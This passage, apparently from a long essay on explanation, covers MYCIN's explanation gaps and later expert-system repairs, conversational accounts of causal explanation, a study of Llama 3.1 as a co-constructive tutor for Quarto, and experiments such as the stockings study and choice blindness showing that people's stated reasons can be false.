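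The missing steps are the same for every patient, so the program could give correct advice without them. Physicians skip them too. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A fuller record of the experts' thoughts at the bedside would probably have omitted the same steps.

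A physician who knows the reason for the rule can tell when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, the physician may accept dark teeth and prescribe tetracycline. Clancey also describes an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who hadn't visited the valley where the fungus lives. Rules that linked the disease to travel would have failed, but someone who knew how people catch it could work out that freak winds had carried the organisms to them.

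Clancey discovered these gaps when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little the existing explanations could help a student. MYCIN had other gaps besides the one in the tetracycline rule. Nothing in it stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so the assumption that children aren't alcoholics appeared only in the order of two conditions. MYCIN often asked one question before another only because of how someone had numbered the rules.

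### The first repair: keeping the reasons

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares running such a program to baking from a recipe, which works even if the cook doesn't know what the baking powder is for. His example was the Digitalis Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis is a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. When a user asked why the Advisor wanted the patient's calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The answer was true but left out what calcium does to the heart.

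Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the Advisor and keep a record of its reasons. This program-writer drew on two stores of knowledge. One held medical facts, for instance that low potassium makes it likelier that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker. Too much digitalis has the same effect, and the result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other store held general methods, such as checking for anything that makes a drug's harmful effects worse and lowering the dose if it is present. The program-writer then proceeded roughly as follows:

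1. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and split this into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It found the general method for that goal and searched the medical facts for findings that can lead to the same dangerous change as too much digitalis. Low potassium and high calcium both matched.
3. For each match it wrote a specific instruction, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose".
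4. It saved the goal, the method and the matching facts along with the instruction.

The old Advisor contained only what step 3 produces. With the record from step 4, the new one could answer a "why?" about potassium by describing the shared effect on the heart and the danger of fibrillation. If the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the parallel with potassium. It could also leave out bookkeeping steps that would interest only a programmer. XPLAIN therefore adapted to its audience a little, but Swartout credits the better explanations mainly to the saved reasons and much less to improvements in how the program produced English.

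Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old Advisor assumed that myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it reduced the dose accordingly. When Swartout tried to fit this into the new system, the assumption failed a check that the two effects on the heart add together. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The old program's explanation for reducing the dose was therefore an accurate description of the program, but it was wrong about how the disease affects patients.

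XPLAIN couldn't handle questions about how a word was used in the program. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the old Advisor and asked questions aloud. When the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one of them wondered if "stable" could describe kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before. To clear this up, a system would need some model of how the user's understanding of a word differed from the way the program used it.

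### The second repair: trying again

In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) argue that explanation needs a dialogue, and that expert systems of the time couldn't clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood or take a follow-up question in context. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes how their approach worked in a program that suggested improvements to Lisp code.

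Before answering, the system set a goal for the user, such as knowing what a certain term means. It chose a strategy for reaching that goal from a library, based on the conversation so far and its stored information about the user. It then broke the strategy into smaller goals until it had a series of single statements to make. It saved the whole plan, including the strategies it had not chosen and any assumptions about what the user knew.

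In Paris's example, the program advises replacing a Lisp command for storing a value with a more general one. The user asks why, and the program answers that the change will make the code easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the code easier to maintain. But most people who ask this want to know why *this change* would help, and the new system could work that out from its saved plan. It answers that the recommended command can store values in "generalized variables", while the old one can store them only in simple variables. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?"

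MYCIN could not have responded to a user who said "Huh?". This system looks up what its definition was meant to achieve and what strategy it used, then chooses a different strategy and gives two examples.

But the second repair depends on the first. When the user asks for reasons, the system, much like XPLAIN, gets them from a record of how it derived its advice from general principles. Without that record, it could reword its advice but not give reasons for it. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree with this piece of advice, and thinks it is critical that those who do can see the reason behind it.

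The system also tries again only if the user complains, and someone who has misunderstood the definition without noticing won't type "Huh?". Human explainers can do better by monitoring (watching for signs of what the explainee has grasped) and scaffolding (adjusting their help as the explainee progresses).

### Walton's conditions for success

In 1993, Clancey regretted having thought of MYCIN as an all-knowing expert. He said this was why he hadn't discussed explanation as "a kind of negotiation, a joint construction", an idea for which he cited Moore and Swartout. He particularly criticized the assumption that knowledge is transferred from experts to a program and then to its users.

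Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, builds on the same line of AI research but keeps the word "transfer". On his theory, an explanation is a move in a dialogue, and it succeeds when it transfers understanding from the speaker to the hearer. His main conditions are these:

- Both parties accept the fact in question, and the hearer asks about it.
- The speaker has some knowledge, understanding or information about it that the hearer lacks, and also understands how the hearer sees the matter.
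- The speaker supplies a chain of reasoning that ends in the fact, and the hearer understands each premise and each step.
- The hearer now understands what they previously didn't.

If only some of these hold, the speaker has merely attempted an explanation. This is close to the constitution claim, but it is about whether an explanation succeeds, and it allows for explanations that fail.

Suppose a student asks MYCIN why a six-year-old can't have tetracycline. If the student wants to know why the program left the drug out, MYCIN can cite the rule and the child's age. The student can follow every step of that reasoning, so the explanation may well succeed. If the student wants to know why the rule is right, the explanation fails because MYCIN contains no reasoning that supports the rule, and further questions won't change that. A pharmacist who knows about chelation could answer.

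It is harder to say how the pharmacist would know that the student had understood. Walton treats understanding as a matter of what people have publicly accepted in the dialogue, but he explicitly leaves open how to judge whether a particular explanation has succeeded. Some test of understanding seems necessary, and Clancey's exception suggests one. The pharmacist could describe a child with a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will cure, and ask the student what to prescribe. A student who has grasped that the harm is to the teeth will prescribe tetracycline, while one who has only memorised the rule may not. Reciting the five steps wouldn't be enough, because a student can learn them by heart.

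Passing a test doesn't guarantee that the explanation was true. Clancey reports that medical students long thought of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis rather than viral or fungal meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule. Teacher and students accept every step, and the students will make the right diagnosis. Walton's conditions seem to count this as a success, because he bases understanding on acceptance rather than on knowledge, which would have to be true. This case resembles Jon's lecture about black holes in nerve cells, except that these students would do well on a hospital ward.

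### Where the missing reason was

MYCIN is good evidence that access to a system's internals isn't enough for explanation. Its rules were in plain English and its traces accurately showed its reasoning, yet a student could read them all and still not know why children shouldn't take tetracycline.

It is weaker evidence for the substitution claim because the program didn't contain the reason, so dialogue couldn't have drawn it out. Swartout's repair worked by adding knowledge of medical causes, and Moore and Swartout's system could give reasons only because its builders had added that kind of knowledge too.

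Salmon or Craver could even count the case in their favour. They could say that MYCIN's internals explain why it didn't recommend tetracycline, but that the reason the child shouldn't have the drug lies mostly inside the child. Clancey was asking about the second, so on this reading his full access to MYCIN's internals couldn't give him the answer. This seems right but incomplete, because the explanation also depends on the judgement that dark teeth are bad, which isn't a fact about anyone's body.

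Still, an attempt to teach revealed what was missing. The people who wrote MYCIN's rules believed it solved problems well without the missing knowledge, and for ordinary cases they seem to have been right, so its results gave them little reason to look for a gap. The builders learned which knowledge to add from what explainees needed, but they had to get the knowledge itself from medicine.

The traces were still the right place to look for questions about the program itself, such as whether it had relied on a mistyped test result. They were easy to produce because people had written MYCIN's internals as rules, which is not true of a neural network. In his 1993 notes, Clancey says with hindsight he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON, and challenged them to find new cases where it failed and explain why. To do that, they would have had to understand both the program's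 rules and the medicine the rules left out.

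## Explaining a board game: understanding built in conversation

MYCIN gave the same answer to WHY no matter who was typing. But people adjust their explanations to the listener, usually without noticing, and psychologists have tried to work out the rules they follow.

The best-known rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described what speakers expect of each other when they cooperate. His four *maxims of conversation* are roughly these:

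- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People often break these rules on purpose, and listeners then look for the reason. In an example from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, someone asks what the food was like and hears that it was "certainly healthy", which a listener would not take as praise.

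Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that a good explanation follows Grice's maxims. Suppose a train crashes. It would have stayed on the track if it had been going more slowly, or carrying less, or if one of the rails had not been bent. But trains run at that speed and with that load every day, and anyone who asks about the crash probably assumes this. The bent rail made this journey different, so people call it *the* cause. An inspector who already knew about the rail would learn nothing from this answer and might want to hear about the speed. Hilton thinks every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", much like van Fraassen's contrast classes.

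The setting can change the answer too. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, repeat an example from the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. A hammer hits the face of a watch and the glass breaks. Most people would say the glass broke because the hammer hit it. But if this happens in a watch factory, where workers test watches by hitting them with hammers, people are more inclined to say the glass broke because it had a defect.

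In an experiment that Miller describes, Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people fit their explanations to the listener. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to choose an unusual factor that they thought the listener hadn't heard of, so their explanations of the same assault varied with the listener.

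Listeners rely on the maxims as well. Tetlock and Boettger told people how many hours a week a student spent studying and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, people predicted higher grades if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when participants heard that the details had been picked at random. People had apparently assumed that the details mattered because someone had mentioned them. An explainer can therefore mislead people with a true but irrelevant fact.

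### Which cause people mention, and which they believe in

The two-stage account in Miller's survey also comes from Hilton. In it, an explainer first finds the cause and then conveys it. One objection is that the conversation begins only at the second stage. If the crash investigators haven't found the bent rail, they can't find it by being clear and relevant.

Cheng and Novick make a more specific version of this objection, suggesting that conversational rules may account for which causes people *mention*, but not for which factors they *believe* to be causes. They imagine a mother whose garden is thriving while the neighbours' plants have withered. When her three-year-old asks why, she says that she waters and feeds her plants more often. She adds that plants also need sunlight, but that both gardens get the same amount. The sunlight is news to the child, but the mother doesn't think it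 caused the difference. When a visiting friend asks, she says only that she is less conscientious about the drought than her neighbours. She doesn't mention watering her plants, although she still believes it made them grow.

Cheng and Novick propose that people decide what is a cause by comparing how often the effect happens with and without a given factor:

ΔP = P(effect, when the factor is present) − P(effect, when the factor is absent)

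People make this comparison within a *focal set*, the events that the context brings to mind. A factor that noticeably raises the chance of the effect is a cause. If a factor is present in every event in the set, people can't work out ΔP because they have no events without it for comparison. They then treat the factor as an *enabling condition* if it makes a difference in some other set of events, as oxygen does for fires, and as irrelevant if it doesn't.

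This works well for the watch. Outside the factory, the focal set contains watches on wrists and bedside tables. Hammers hit very few of them, and those few break far more often than the rest, so the blow is the cause. Inside the factory, every watch gets hit. Suppose the workers test 1,000 watches, and 18 of the 20 with defective glass break, along with 49 of the other 980. ΔP for the defect is 18/20 − 49/980 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. ΔP can't be calculated for the blow, because there are no unhit watches to compare.

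On this account, context determines, before anyone speaks, which watches to compare, so a worker alone on the night shift would still blame the defect. Once we know which watches to compare, the numbers depend on those watches and not on who is asking.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give conversation a larger role. They base a formal theory of causal explanation on principles of conversation, and from it they recover the qualities that people generally value in explanations and some subtle effects of norms on people's causal judgements. They conclude that philosophers have to understand the communicative side of explanation before they can make progress on the rest. Their theory is a good answer to anyone who thinks that communication only affects how an explanation is presented, but it answers the objection about the crash investigators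 less well. They treat explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and whether the train would have stayed on the track if the rail had been straight depends on the train and the rail.

### What Miller brought into AI

Most of this psychology was unfamiliar to people working on *explainable AI*, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. According to Miller, they mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thought this was risky, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help everyone else. He drew four main lessons from his survey of more than 250 publications.

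People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not the whole list, and biases affect which ones they choose. They prefer causes to statistics, so a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. And they explain things *to* someone, taking into account what they think that person believes.

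Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The user asks how it knows, and it highlights the legs it counted. The answer is exemplary in both form and content, but Miller could stipulate that the program counted legs. A real neural network might have relied on a cobweb instead, and an answer about legs would have sounded just as good.

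Miller recognizes this. He describes explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of a decision, which someone has to find first. The builders of expert systems took dialogue more seriously than their successors did, and Miller plausibly guesses that this is because programs like MYCIN were fairly readable to begin with, whereas neural network researchers have had to put most of their effort into simplifying the model.

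### When the question itself changes

Miller calls explanation a transfer of knowledge. In 2021 Katharina Rohlfing and a large group of linguists, psychologists, computer scientists and others argued that this view leaves out too much. They proposed instead that the two parties co-construct an explanation, and that even the thing being explained can change as they talk.

They made three criticisms of earlier work on explainable AI. First, researchers tended to regard an explanation as complete once it accurately described a system's internals, so the explainee had only to receive it. Second, researchers who did consider the explainee mostly just personalised the explanation, assessing the person's expertise and preferences at the start but not following how that person's understanding developed. Third, researchers assumed that people arrive with a fixed gap in their knowledge, although filling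 one gap may reveal another.

The board game Quarto is a convenient example. It has sixteen squares and sixteen pieces, and each piece is tall or short, dark or light, round or square, and hollow or solid. Players take turns placing pieces, and whoever completes a line of four that share a feature wins. The game is interesting because your opponent chooses the piece you have to place.

Imagine that Ines is teaching the game to Tom, who asks how you win. She says you win by completing a line of four pieces that share a feature, such as being tall. Tom says he'll collect the tall ones, then. Ines realises he assumes each player has their own pieces, which she hadn't thought to rule out. So she hands him a piece, tells him to put it anywhere he likes, and asks him to choose one for her.

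Tom now wants to know why he would ever give her a good piece. He started with a different question and couldn't have asked this one two minutes earlier. Ines responds by setting up one line with three tall pieces and another with three dark ones, and asks which piece he would give her. He offers a short dark piece. She silently points to the second line. He takes the piece back and gives her a short light one. The next time she sets up a position, she lets him choose a piece without help.

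Ines is monitoring and scaffolding, which Rohlfing and colleagues consider essential. She monitors Tom by asking him questions and by noticing signs such as his plan to collect tall pieces. *Scaffolding* means adjusting the help to fit. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond their abilities, where the adult is supposed to withdraw the help as the child improves. Tom can do some of this too, as when he asks about the good piece and shows Ines what to explain next.

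Rohlfing and colleagues also put this into symbols, which in a simplified notation look like this:

- C(t) is what the explainee understands at time t.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t).
- G(t) is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.
- Δ(G(t), M(t)) is the difference between the last two, which the explainer tries to reduce.

When Tom announces his plan, Ines revises M. When he asks about giving away good pieces, she revises G, which until then had covered only the rules. She never has direct access to C, so she may think Tom has understood and stop too early.

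The notation has no symbol for the rules of Quarto. Suppose Ines has forgotten that diagonal lines count. She may monitor and scaffold perfectly until Tom understands the game exactly as she does, and by this measure there is nothing left to explain. Their mistake does little harm in a board game, because somebody will eventually look at the rules. But the framework describes only how two people come to share an understanding, so something else has to make that understanding correct.

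There is some evidence that monitoring helps. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Following building instructions isn't quite the same as understanding an explanation, though, and Rohlfing and colleagues said researchers still had to check whether the finding carries over.

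### A test with 277 people

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Leandra Fichtel and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the 2021 framework, tried this with a language model as the explainer. They asked people recruited online to learn about Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle by chatting with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for up to 15 minutes. Participants were asked to continue until they felt able to explain the topic to someone else. Of the 300 people who finished, the researchers kept the data from the 277 who had stuck to the task.

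About half the participants talked to a model whose plain prompt told it in one sentence to act as an explainer. The others talked to the same model with a longer prompt that defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both without drawing attention to them.

Afterwards everyone took two tests. One measured *comprehension*, or knowledge of the topic, with 14 statements to mark as correct or incorrect. The other measured *enabledness*, the ability to use that knowledge, with five multiple-choice questions about practical situations. In Ines's lesson, knowing that any shared feature will do is comprehension, while picking a safe piece to hand over takes enabledness. The participants also rated their own understanding of the topic, and how much the model had taken their understanding into account and encouraged them to think.

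| Average over all three topics | Plain prompt | Co-constructive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as co-constructive (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension test | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness test | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The longer prompt clearly changed the conversations. People wrote more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2), gave more information and explanations of their own, and noticed that the model was more attentive. But in the table, only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Fichtel and colleagues say this result contradicts their expectation that co-constructive behaviour would improve understanding.

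The study could have missed a small improvement. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the longer prompt is unlikely to have raised average comprehension by more than about 3 percentage points, or half a question out of 14. The enabledness test is less informative because it had only five questions, and the true difference there could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8. For Quarto alone, enabledness was 66.1 per cent with the longer prompt and 59.6 per cent with the plain one. This is the largest gap in favour of the longer prompt on either test, but with 46 people in each group it may well be due to chance.

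The scores are also less impressive than they look. Someone who guessed on every statement in the comprehension test would get about half of them right, so 75 per cent is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Nobody took the tests before the conversation, so part of the gain over guessing may come from what people already knew. Their confidence rose in both groups, from about 2.5 to nearly 4 out of 5.

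With the longer prompt, fewer people had middling comprehension scores and more had high or low ones. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-construction helped some participants, which the averages may hide. If so, co-construction presumably set others back. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around the average, was only slightly larger (16.6 points against 15.6), so the difference seems to matter little.

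In the group with the longer prompt, people who explained more themselves tended to score higher. This fits other research in which people learned better by explaining things to themselves. But the correlation is weak (0.16, where 1 is perfect), and people who have understood a game are better able to explain it. Scores also rose just as much with the amount of explaining the *model* did, as one would expect if people simply learned from being told things.

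### Was the model a bad tutor?

Supporters of the theory can reply that the model monitored and scaffolded badly, so the experiment didn't really test co-construction. Two of the Quarto conversations give this reply some support.

One participant talked to the model with the plain prompt. Nearly four minutes in, the model ended a message by offering to discuss strategy. The participant instead asked whether players hold any pieces or play each one as soon as they receive it. The model answered within seconds and again offered to discuss strategy. The participant then asked whether there are four square pieces, four round, four dark, four light, and so on. There are actually eight of each, because every piece has four features at once. Someone who hasn't grasped this can't follow advice about strategy, and Ines would have gone back to the pieces.

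The other participant had the model with the co-constructive prompt, which included an instruction to ask checking questions. The model asked for a situation in which a player might make a move that looks unhelpful but is strategically good. More than three minutes later the participant wrote "I have another question, excuse me", and asked whether the player who selects the piece wins by forcing the other to put it in certain areas. But the player who places a piece can put it on any empty square, and only that player can complete a line. The model's question was about strategy, while the participant was still unsure how anyone wins and had to interrupt to get help.

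The researchers also looked at how the model responded when participants showed that they hadn't understood something, which they found in 14 conversations with the co-constructive prompt. According to a formula based on sentence and word length, the model's explanations then became about 15 per cent easier to read on sleep and 14 per cent easier on black holes, but 38 per cent harder on Quarto. This is thin evidence, because the 14 conversations are spread over three topics and were found with a classifier that makes many mistakes. Simpler wording is also only one way to help, and the formula wouldn't measure others, such as Ines pointing at the board. Still, the result is consistent with the two conversations, in which the model asked questions but didn't make much use of what people told it.

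The model, Llama 3.1, also dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so a current model might well do better with the same prompt. The study is much more informative about what happened when a model of that generation was told to co-construct than about what good co-construction can achieve.

So the reply is fair, but its supporters could give it after any disappointing result. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what good monitoring and scaffolding look like and which result would count against them. They might also object that 14 prepared statements can't adequately capture an explanandum that changes during the conversation. That would be reasonable if participants had been free to wander off the topic, but they knew what they had to learn and that they would answer questions about it.

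A better test would start with explainers whom independent judges had already rated good at both skills, perhaps experienced human tutors. Each tutor would teach Quarto to one learner, and a second learner would watch a recording. Both would hear the same explanations, but only the first could ask questions and have the tutor respond to their mistakes. A week later, both would have to choose safe pieces in positions they had never seen. If the learners who watched did as well as those taught in person over many pairs, the result would count heavily against the theory. If those taught in person did better, it would support the theory as an account of how people come to understand things.

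Neither result would establish the constitution claim that the exchange is necessary for any explanation. The leaflet in the Quarto box is already a problem for that claim, because plenty of people have learned the game from it without asking anyone anything. If the reply is that the leaflet's writer anticipated readers' questions, as writers of good leaflets do, then the "exchange" is one that a single person imagined in advance, which is much closer to the communication claim.

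### Understanding Quarto and understanding the model

All of this concerns how well people understood a topic. In the experiment, Llama explained the board game Quarto, black holes and sleep, but not itself. The researchers could mark the answers because others had already established the facts. Quarto has printed rules, and a physicist and the head of a sleep laboratory checked the questions on the other two topics.

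An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller summarises, comes closer to the question of how a system works. They gave people song recommendations from a program, with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness, and then asked why the program had recommended those songs. People formed the best mental models of the program from explanations that were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. The researchers could tell good mental models from bad ones because they knew how the program worked.

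Nobody has a comparable answer key for most of what a large language model does. A more attentive manner could therefore do some harm if it makes people trust a model more without helping them judge it. Over-reliance comes up again with credit decisions. The participant who wanted to know about the pieces could have asked Llama why it kept bringing up strategy. Llama would no doubt have produced a reason, and perhaps checked that the participant had followed it, but neither of the study's tests could have shown whether the reason was true.

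## Shoppers and stockings: can people report the causes of their choices?

Psychologists can sometimes check a person's stated reason in a way that nobody could check Llama's, because they can set up a cause themselves and then ask about it. In the best-known example, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by in a supposed consumer survey looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality.

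Nearly four times as many people chose the right-most pair as the left-most. The paper doesn't give figures for the two in the middle. When the interviewer asked why, people talked about the stockings, and Nisbett and Wilson give knit, weave and sheerness as examples of plausible reasons. Nobody mentioned the pair's position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four nightgowns that really were different.

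People can be just as wrong about how they solved a problem. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They then tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, explained his solution by describing a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

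### Observers who gave the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people infer these reasons from ordinary theories about what causes what, rather than finding them by looking inward. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may just have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people they most dislike weren't there.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file said she was attractive, was academically outstanding, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each of these five facts had affected each judgement.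 The researchers measured each fact's actual effect by comparing readers who had been given it with readers who hadn't.

Another group, the observers, never saw a file and answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The table shows how closely the average answers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
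|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The match matters because the observers couldn't have looked into the readers' minds. If a stranger with a one-line summary gives the same account of your judgement as you do, your account needn't contain anything you learned by looking inward. This is true even of intelligence, where the readers were right. Everyone knows that good academic results are supposed to suggest intelligence, and the observers' guesses were slightly more accurate than the readers' reports (0.98).

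But a match shows only that people could have produced their reports without special access to their own minds. They may still have such access. If two people give the same directions to the station, both may be repeating what they have heard, or one may have just walked there. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner make the related complaint that the comparison with observers is confounded as a test of whether people have access.

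### Reasons for choices people hadn't made

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could show that position influenced the shoppers as a whole, but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Almost thirty years later, researchers at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to test individuals.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across, and for some pairs asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to give the participant the face they had just rejected.

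Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they identified in an interview afterwards are included. In the other cases they generally explained why they had preferred the face they had been handed. Some of the reasons could only have been about the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Independent raters who didn't know which choices were real found no difference between the explanations for real and swapped choices in how emotional, detailed or confident they were.

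In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) analysed the reasons 80 people gave for their choices in a second experiment. The participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. One said that a face they had rejected "reminds me of a friend", and another admired its "generous nose". The reasons for real choices were no more convincing; one person cited evenly sized irises. With some participants, the experimenter made the questioning more conversational by nodding, smiling and asking "what else did you think of?", and their answers averaged 97 words instead of 20. Word counts and a computer analysis of meaning showed very few differences between the reasons for real and swapped choices.

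The effect extends beyond faces. Hall (2010) describes a test in which people chose between two tastes or two smells and were then given the other one to sample as if they had chosen it. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two tastes were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### From a satisfying answer to a true one

Critics of the idea that explanation is reached in conversation can draw the following inference from these experiments:

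1. A person gives a sincere, fluent answer to "why did you choose that?", and the person who asked is satisfied.
2. The answer is false about the cause. The experimenters know this because they arranged the stockings or swapped the photographs.
3. The exchange would have gone just as well if the answer had been true.
4. So the success of the exchange is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

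Step 3 does most of the work. A satisfying answer is evidence for a true one only if

P(satisfying answer, if the reason is true) > P(satisfying answer, if the reason is false)

For the photographs, the raters could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart, which suggests that the two probabilities are about equal. The warmth and detail of an answer would therefore have given an experimenter no more reason to believe it.

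This doesn't mean that most of the reasons people give are false. Johansson and his colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, on which we should suspect the explanations of real choices too. But an explanation can look just like a false one and still be true. We need something other than their appearance to tell them apart.

### Objections to the experiments

Fifty-two shoppers is a small sample, but the preference for the right-hand side is probably real. If 20 had chosen the right-most pair and 5 the left-most, for example, chance would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

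Small samples are a bigger problem for Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people reported an influence that *wasn't* there. In one study, 90 students rated a film. Some watched it with a power saw running in the hall, some watched it out of focus, and some had no distraction. Of those who heard the saw, 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, yet the group's average ratings were no lower than those of the students without distractions. But with perhaps 30 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, and an average can hide a few people whose ratings the noise did lower. The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look for a similar reason. Each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant, so the figures near zero don't rule out some real insight.

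Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so, as they acknowledge, we can't infer from the studies how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Another common objection is that people may have known the cause of a choice but forgotten it by the time they were asked. The objection is weak against the stockings study, because the interviewer asked shoppers for their reasons as soon as they had chosen. But Nisbett and Wilson accept that people might report causes more accurately if someone coached them beforehand and interrupted them in the middle of deciding.

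The most interesting objection is about what the interviewer asked. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) develops an argument that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. Suppose a shopper works along the row from left to right with the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". Each pair is no worse than the one before, so each becomes the new favourite, and the shopper ends up with the right-most pair after considering only quality. Position affected only the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

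This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, and it shows that it would have been fairer to ask how they compared the pairs. But the rule can't fully explain their choices, since anyone who followed it exactly would have chosen the right-most pair, and not everyone did. The defence also doesn't make their explanations faithful. A shopper who says the fourth pair was sheerer than the others is giving a false explanation of why they chose it *rather than* the first. Anyone who believed that explanation would wrongly expect the shopper to choose the same pair if the interviewer reversed the row.

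*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, objects that psychologists have confused introspecting on a decision with knowing what caused it. If so, the shoppers may have been good at introspection. But someone who asks why a shopper chose the fourth pair usually wants to know the cause.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

The photograph experiments have a different problem, which is that people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran computer versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participant reported it. Many participants also didn't mention swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments mostly revealed a reluctance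 to speak up.

Other results support the same conclusion. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10 per cent of the swaps at the time and about 55 per cent afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), people saw altered versions of ratings they had given to faces. They missed nearly 41 per cent of the alterations, but when they later learned that some ratings were wrong and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered figure only 3 per cent of the time.

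Some of the original effect probably comes from people who noticed the swap but didn't say so, though it is hard to say how much. People's pupils can widen without their knowing that anything is wrong, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate what they noticed. In the first Lund experiment, 84 per cent of those who had shown no sign of noticing said they would notice such a swap, and many were astonished to learn what had happened.

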